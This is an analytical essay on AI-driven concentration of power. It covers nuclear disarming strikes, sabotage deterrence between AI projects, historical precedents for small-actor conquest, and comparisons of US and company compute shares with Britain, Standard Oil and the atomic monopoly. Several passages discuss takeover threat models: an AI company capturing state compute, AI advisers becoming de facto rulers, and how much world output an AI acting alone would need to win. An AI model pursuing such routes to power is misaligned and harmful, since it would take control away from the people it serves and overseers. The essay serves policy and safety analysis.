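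An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that would order their launch, or intercept the missiles in flight. Destroying them all requires a nearly perfect attack. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5%, and on average three survive. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, at least one weapon survives about a quarter of the time. Missing just one submarine could be disastrous, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real targets.

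Strategists disagree about how much a few surviving weapons matter. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of an arsenal gains an attacker little, because the other 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, since losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. If a government with better AI shared the American view, it might make bolder threats even if it couldn't disarm its rival completely.

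*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a concrete version of Davidson's argument. Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country with the best AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same. That country could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

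Pimpale's numbers don't fully support this. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to the price of the missile. In the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of the remaining costs, which include materials and welding. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products because they involve more paperwork and need staff with security clearances.

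A rich enough country might not need cheap interceptors. If two countries spend the same fraction of their output on this contest, one that is five times as rich can spend up to five times as much as its rival to stop each weapon. If growth made it fifty times as rich, it could afford Pimpale's original ratio of 10 to 1. Economic size could therefore matter again when the gap in wealth is extreme, as Davidson suggests, unless the poorer country spent a far larger share of its output on weapons.

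The weaker side also has cheap ways to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, decoys, and faster-moving launchers. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port, or Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon. They say a missile defence now under discussion in the United States might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI would help those hiding weapons as well as those looking for them, for example by guiding underwater drones that imitate submarines. The essay predicts that any lead in this contest will be brief and hard to recognise.

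Winter-Levy adds that rivals might not notice if the United States became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, but they would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors. Davidson's route to dominance, in which a country outgrows the rest of the world, would require an enormous amount of visible building, and rivals could add weapons or attack before it was finished. Davidson may well be right that a rival's deterrent would fail against a country with 99% of world output and much better technology, but a share of 50% or 70% gives much weaker grounds for expecting this.

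### Coalitions and sabotage

Weaker states can also band together. If a leader has 40% of world output, the others have 60%, but they outweigh the leader only if most of them cooperate. If countries with 20% stay neutral, the two sides are equal, and if those countries join the leader, its side has a majority. Napoleon's France broke up several coalitions before one defeated it in 1814. After 1945, most of the richer countries allied with the United States instead of against it.

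Rivals who can't match the leader might try to sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to see any bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival, because the leader might either succeed or lose control of its AI. Rivals could respond with anything from secret cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and think it already exists between the major powers because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

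There are several reasons to doubt that MAIM would work. Radioactive dust revealed the first Soviet bomb test, but an AI project may cross the important threshold without producing any comparable signal. The Modern War Institute essay notes that DeepSeek's progress surprised people even though the company published its work. Rivals might strike too late, or attack a project that was never a threat. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only if it began before the leader had finished training good enough AI, and that attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

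Nuclear deterrence also protects the leader. If Russia's arsenal prevents the United States from dictating to it, the American arsenal should make Russia very reluctant to bomb American data centres. Secret cyberattacks are less risky, but they may only delay a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Bertrand Russell's proposals about the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. In both cases the stronger side was considering attacking the weaker one, so neither shows that a weaker state would dare to attack the leader.

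A treaty would be safer, but Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign one that benefited only its rivals. The leader might have more reason to sign if it feared losing control of its own AI.

### How Cortés and Pizarro took two empires

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo argued that an actor does not need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. His main examples were the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru.

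Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, but either force was tiny compared with an Aztec empire of several million people. Cortés fought some local groups and allied with others on his way to the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of perhaps 200,000. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, received him there, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to govern through him.

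Cortés had no permission for any of this, and in 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. But the people of Tenochtitlán rebelled, Moctezuma died, and the Spanish fled with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and in 1521 Cortés returned with 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The city fell after a siege of about three months.

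Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother, and Atahualpa agreed to meet him. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* puts Atahualpa's army nearby at about 40,000 men, or roughly 240 for each of Pizarro's men. The Spanish ambushed Atahualpa's attendants, captured him and collected a huge ransom, then executed him in 1533. They took the capital, Cuzco, with local allies and ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. He later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not crush the last Inca resistance until 1572.

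### Allies, disease and captured rulers

In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Spanish were about 1% of the attacking army or less. Kokotajlo puts the defenders at between 80,000 and 300,000, and the two sides may have been about equal in number. Cortés's victory is better evidence that a small group can come to lead a large coalition than that it can defeat a large group. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, but the conquistadors had not been overwhelming on their own, since the Aztecs had driven them out of the city the year before.

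Many readers of Kokotajlo's essay thought he had underestimated disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox about as much as military strength and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo replied that the disease came with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after Cortés had captured Moctezuma, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. Disease therefore can't explain his early success, but it could still have decided the siege. The epidemic killed Moctezuma's successor within months and weakened the city before Cortés came back. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so helped cause the civil war.

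Kokotajlo also argued that disease could not have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90%. Even a tenth of Atahualpa's army would have outnumbered Pizarro's men by more than 20 to 1. A critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people may lose nearly all of its ability to organise, so its strength falls by much more than its population. For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but dropped this limit after reading three history books.

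His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, doesn't depend on disease. With about a thousand European soldiers at a time, Albuquerque seized several of the main Indian Ocean trading ports between 1510 and 1515, sometimes from enemies with more cannon. But he took ports rather than whole empires, and Portugal had excellent ships. He also failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left a gap in the trade monopoly he was trying to create.

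Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had better technology, though not vastly better, and more experience of this kind of conquest. Some readers thought he underrated horses and steel, which the Aztecs and Incas had never faced. In Peru, capturing the ruler, Atahualpa, probably mattered more than technology or experience. His army held back while he was a prisoner, and Pizarro could use the empire's own chain of command against it.

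Small Spanish forces did much worse where there was no such chain of command. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central ruler, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and remained largely independent until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo considered whether he had cherry-picked his cases and decided he had not, but he didn't discuss these failures.

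The conquistadors also lost long-term control of what they took to Spain, a large state that had contributed little to the original expeditions. According to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, the Spanish Crown grew wary of Cortés's wealth and popularity and curtailed his power. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541.

### Taking over a state from inside

The British East India Company's takeover of Bengal is a closer precedent for an AI company. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive faced the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Clive had secretly promised to make Mir Jafar, an enemy commander, ruler if he held his troops back. The company won, installed Mir Jafar and received about £2.5 million. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, and the Crown took over its territory in 1858.

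A takeover from inside can increase an actor's share much faster than growth. Davidson's imaginary AI company owns 0.25% of the world's physical capital. If it gained control of a country with 25%, its leader-to-rest ratio would rise from 1:399 to 1:3, a factor of 133. Britain's share of world output took centuries to rise eightfold. The factor of 133 exaggerates the company's gain, because even the American government doesn't control most of America's capital.

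Kokotajlo describes how a leading AI company could persuade the government to merge the country's compute into one project to beat China, on terms that put the company's own AI or managers in charge. Rival companies would lose their compute without anyone openly confiscating it. His conquistador essay also imagines a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers. That side wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

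In the past, people who seized a government still needed soldiers and officials to obey them, which gave thousands of people a chance to refuse. Davidson worries that obedient AI systems could replace many of those people. If they did, a small group would find it easier both to seize a state and to keep control of it.

### Is half of world output an upper bound?

One of Kokotajlo's readers proposed using half of world output as an upper bound on what an AI would need. An AI that controlled more than half could probably win by military force, even if it had no special talent for persuasion or strategy. A forecaster could start from 50% and lower the estimate to allow for methods that require a smaller share, such as gaining control of a government. The reader suggested basing a lower bound on what the most persuasive people in history had achieved. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could forecast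 world output well enough for this approach to be much use.

The military argument supports a figure below 50%. The world spends about 2.5% of its output on armed forces, so an actor that had 3% of world output and spent all of it on weapons would outspend all the world's armies combined. It would still lack the weapons and training that those armies have built up over decades, and other countries would probably raise their spending once they noticed.

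Nuclear deterrence is a reason to doubt that 50% is an upper bound. The United States and its allies already produce about half of world output and can't command Russia or North Korea, though they are many governments and the proposal was about a single AI. Pimpale's earlier essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that deterrence fails if retaliation can't hurt an opponent in a way that matters to it. An AI might not care about the cities a government would protect, although it would still need power stations and data centres. Half of world output is therefore a more plausible upper bound for an AI acting on its own than for a state, but in both cases the bound assumes that the actor can direct everything it nominally controls.

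### Questions to ask of any precedent

Anyone who uses a past leader's share as a benchmark for AI should ask:

- Was the holder a single decision-maker? A company usually is, and a country usually isn't.
- Could rivals retaliate? They may be able to do so with an army, a court case or nuclear weapons, and the answer can differ between opponents.
- Who owned the complementary inputs, meaning the other things the holder needed to use its advantage? Owners of scarce inputs can demand a large part of the gains, but only if they can protect themselves. Cortés depended on his allies' warriors, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them.
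- Was the holder willing to use the advantage? Bostrom counts an unused advantage as decisive. Pimpale requires "plausible political will", because a weapon that its owner would never use may not change anyone's behaviour. On his definition, American restraint before 1949 counts against a decisive advantage.

The table gives rough answers for the four main precedents and for Cortés.

| Precedent | Single decision-maker? | Could rivals retaliate? | Main complementary inputs | Willing to use the advantage? |
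|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1860 | No, private firms held most of it | The great powers could, China hardly | Foreign raw cotton and markets | Often overseas, rarely in Europe |
| United States, 1950 | No | Yes, the Soviet Union in Europe | Allies' bases and troops | For limited aims |
| Standard Oil, 1880 | Yes | Competitors hardly, governments yes | Crude oil and railroads | Yes |
| American nuclear monopoly | Yes, the president | Yes, by invading Western Europe | Overseas bases and target intelligence | No, after Japan's surrender |
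| Cortés, 1521 | Mostly | Only within Mexico | Local warriors and supplies | Yes |

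## Comparing today's AI shares with the four precedents

About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, while Britain never had more than 23% of world manufacturing. Britain once had about two-thirds of the newest industries, which is a fairer comparison. No AI company's share of compute comes close to Standard Oil's share of refining. Rivals match the best AI models within months, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb.

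### American and Chinese shares

*Geopolitics of AI*, a list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the newest estimate of where AI chips go. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), it could do so because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them.

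The American share of new compute is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch AI's figures, says the United States received 60–63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The United States therefore went from receiving about 1.6 times as much new compute as the rest of the world combined to about 3.5 times as much.

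Older estimates are similar but use less data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* gives a US share of 74% for May 2025, apparently from the same dataset. That dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI clusters by performance. The customs records are a more independent check.

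China's share is harder to estimate. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of these, not counting smuggled chips. Smuggling might add 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world total, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

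Even that leaves out data centres abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet. Epoch AI says American export controls generally permit this use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include them and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million, but claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because so little information is public. America's lead over China could therefore be as small as 5 to 1 or as large as 14 to 1, depending on what one counts.

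The United States and China are much closer in their shares of world output than in their shares of compute. The United States has about 25% of world output at market exchange rates and 15% at purchasing power parity, and China has about 17% and 20%. At purchasing power parity, China has the larger economy but perhaps a seventh of America's compute.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Most companies that develop the best AI models own few of the chips they use. The table shows estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The ownership figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from longform.social, which reposted a press report on Epoch AI's data. The usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover only the part of each company that develops leading models.

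| Company | Compute owned | Compute used for leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | – |
| Meta | about 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | – |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | about 0.55 | 0.6 |

Google owned about 25% of the world total. Epoch AI puts the combined share of the five biggest owners at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures count rented chips as owned by the company that rents them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that outside investors partly own some of the data centres.

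OpenAI probably used the most compute for leading models, but estimates for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, range from 1.0 to 2.5 million chips, so DeepMind may have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% of the chips in operation. The range is wide because new chips take months to install, so only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million may have been running. All five developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, social media recommendation systems and other uses.

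AI companies' revenue is still tiny next to the world economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, or 0.035% of world output at market rates. It had more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion, so the May figure is probably well out of date, but even three times the May figure would be only about 0.1% of world output. Revenue also overstates what Anthropic itself adds to output, since much of the money goes to the owners of its chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

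The industry's spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of world output and far more than any one developer's revenue.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the leading model kept first place for a median of about seven weeks. In May 2026 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

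The seven-week figure makes the American lead look more fragile than it is, because it measures how often companies overtake one another, and the companies at the top have been American. It also counts a narrow lead the same as a wide one.

These gaps also cover only models that outsiders can test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* reports that Anthropic, worried about cyberattacks, first gave its Mythos model only to organisations that would use it to improve their defences. A company that kept its best model entirely to itself could be further ahead than any public ranking showed.

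80,000 Hours puts America's lead over China in compute at about 16 to 1, yet its lead in capability is only six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of this through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers (cited in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). If this is right, America's share of compute overstates its lead in capability, and that lead would grow if American companies could prevent distillation.

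### The precedents side by side

| Holder | What the share measures | Peak share | Years held | What ended it | Nearest AI measure | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | World manufacturing | 23% in 1880 | Near a fifth, 1860–1900 | Larger countries industrialised | US share of AI compute | about 72% |
| United States | World output at purchasing power parity | 27% in 1950, perhaps a third in 1945 | Above a fifth, 1950–2001 | Europe and Japan recovered, then China grew | US share of world output today | about 15% |
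| Standard Oil | American refining capacity | 90–95% in 1880 | Above 60%, 1880–1911 | New oil fields and rivals, then a court-ordered break-up | Largest owner's share of AI compute | Google, about 25% |
| US government | Atomic bombs | 100% | 1945–1949 | The Soviet test | Time China needs to match the best American models | about 6.5 months |

Two of the AI measures match their precedents only loosely. AI companies produce too little of the world's output to compare with the whole American economy in 1950, so that row uses America's present share of world output, which an AI lead would have to raise. The last row uses a length of time because no country or company has a monopoly on advanced AI, and a country or company's share of compute can't show how close it is to getting one.

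### America's compute and Britain's factories

An American share of 72% of compute gives a leader-to-rest ratio of about 2.6 to 1. Britain's 22.9% of world manufacturing in 1880 gives a ratio of 0.3 to 1. America's lead therefore looks nearly nine times as large, but this compares a single new industry with all manufacturing, including handicrafts.

Britain's shares of modern industries are a better match. Britain made 53% of the world's iron in 1860, a ratio of 1.1 to 1 against the rest of the world, and America's ratio in compute is 2.3 times that. Bairoch estimates that Britain also had about two-thirds of the new-technology industries around mid-century, a ratio of 2 to 1, and America's ratio is only 1.3 times that. America's position in compute is therefore somewhat stronger than mid-Victorian Britain's in modern industry. Britain's position was enough to impose treaties on China but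 not on France.

America is further ahead of its nearest rival in AI compute than Britain was in manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's customs figures, America has about seven times as much compute as China, while Britain manufactured 2.8 times as much as the United States in 1860 and 1.6 times as much in 1880. America's lead also seems to be growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

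However, Britain made its own iron, while America depends on Taiwan for most of its AI chips. Compute is more like raw cotton in this respect, since Britain used nearly half of the world's supply in 1860 but grew none of it. A war over Taiwan could cut off most new chips, although America would keep the chips it already had. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

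A country's share of compute also doesn't measure how well it uses AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft report that ranked the United States 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in late 2025, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among the leaders. If Ding is right that great powers rise by spreading a technology through the whole economy, this ranking is a bad sign for the United States, though the number of users is a poor measure of how much AI improves their work. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and its organisations employ 37% of the top AI researchers, while American ones employ 32%.

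### America's compute and the atomic bomb

The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs before 1949, so the United States could threaten a nuclear attack that its rival could not return. China does have a lot of compute, though less than the United States. Epoch AI says that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has nearly three times that much compute. A shortage of compute can slow Chinese developers, but 10% of the world's supply is enough to build advanced AI.

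The American position today is more like its position in 1950, when the Soviet Union had its first few bombs but the United States could still do far more damage. If China matched the best American model tomorrow, American companies could still run about seven times as many copies as China could. This advantage would help a great deal in research, where more copies can do more work, but it would help less in a conflict where a few successful attacks were enough to deter the other side.

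A new capability can still give one developer a brief monopoly. 80,000 Hours calls Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and says people expect China to match it within months. If that takes six and a half months, the monopoly will last about an eighth as long as the atomic one did. But half a year might matter more in AI than it did for atomic weapons, because copying a finished model is much quicker than building a bomb was.

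Control of America's AI compute is also much more divided than control of the atomic bomb was in the 1940s, when the president decided whether to use one. Five companies own most of that compute, and they compete for customers, some of whom are Chinese. The government can restrict what they export, but it does not direct how they use their chips. A forecaster who treats their combined 71% as one actor's share would have to explain how the government would take control of it, and whether it could do so before the lead disappeared.

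### The leading AI company and Standard Oil

Google is the nearest match to Standard Oil by ownership. It owns 25% of the world's AI compute, a ratio of 1 to 3 with everyone else's. Standard's ratio was at least 9 to 1 in 1880, at least 27 times Google's, and 1.8 to 1 in 1911, about five times Google's. Standard's share covered only American refining, but counting only American companies' compute makes little difference. The five biggest owners, all American, own 71% of the world's compute, so Google's share of American-owned compute is at most 25/71, or 35%.

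OpenAI looks even smaller if using compute matters more than owning it. The middle of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is 12.5%, a ratio of 1 to 7 between its share and everyone else's. Standard Oil's ratio in 1880 was 9 to 1, which is 63 times higher. OpenAI uses 28% of the compute used by the five leading developers. Judge Hand thought 33% of a market was certainly not enough for a monopoly, and the only AI share here above that is the upper limit for Google, 35%.

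A more worrying similarity is that some companies control what their competitors need. Standard owned the pipelines that independent refiners relied on, and Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. But Anthropic also rents from Amazon, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year. Refiners in the 1870s had much less choice, because the railroads fixed rates together. If the five big owners of compute also fixed prices together, they would jointly control a share about as large as Standard's in 1906, but their agreement would not show up in ownership figures.

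Standard Oil was also bigger relative to the economy. Anthropic's revenue in May was about 0.14% of American GDP, compared with at most 1.5% for Standard Oil in 1904. But Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, and at that rate it would pass 1.5% of GDP in little more than a year. Epoch AI thinks the even faster growth of early 2026 almost certainly can't continue.

### What would signal a similar concentration

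Standard Oil's share is best compared with a single company's share of compute, whether owned or used. If Google's compute quadrupled every year while everyone else's tripled, Google would reach Standard's 1911 share of 64% in about six years and 90% in eleven or twelve. It could reach these shares much sooner by merging with another large owner of compute, as Standard did with other oil companies. A merged Google and Microsoft would have about 42% of compute.

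Epoch AI describes a faster route for the two leading developers, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This would require everyone else's growth to slow sharply, to about 28% in the fifth year. If the others kept tripling their compute instead, the two companies would have only 51% after five years. Even with 80% between them, each company would have only about 40% unless one grew faster than the other.

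Growth at this speed would eventually show up in economic statistics too. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if spending on AI infrastructure more than doubles each year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, or an eighth of today's world output.

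To regain a lead like the one it had in 1950, America would have to raise its share of world output at purchasing power parity from 15% to 27%. If other countries grew by 3% a year, this would take American growth of about 11% a year for ten years. A rise like Britain's between 1700 and 1870 would take the American share even higher, to 37%. America's share of compute is already larger than Britain's share of modern industry was, so a further rise in compute share would be less informative than a lasting rise in America's share of output.

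Under a monopoly like the nuclear one, the gap between the leader and its rivals would grow by a month every month. The nuclear gap grew this way after July 1945 because no other country had yet reached the point the United States had reached then. China's gap in AI stays near six and a half months only because its developers keep reaching the level of earlier American models. If a year passed without any rival matching a model that was already a year old, the leader would have something close to sole possession. Outsiders would see this only if the leader let them test the model.
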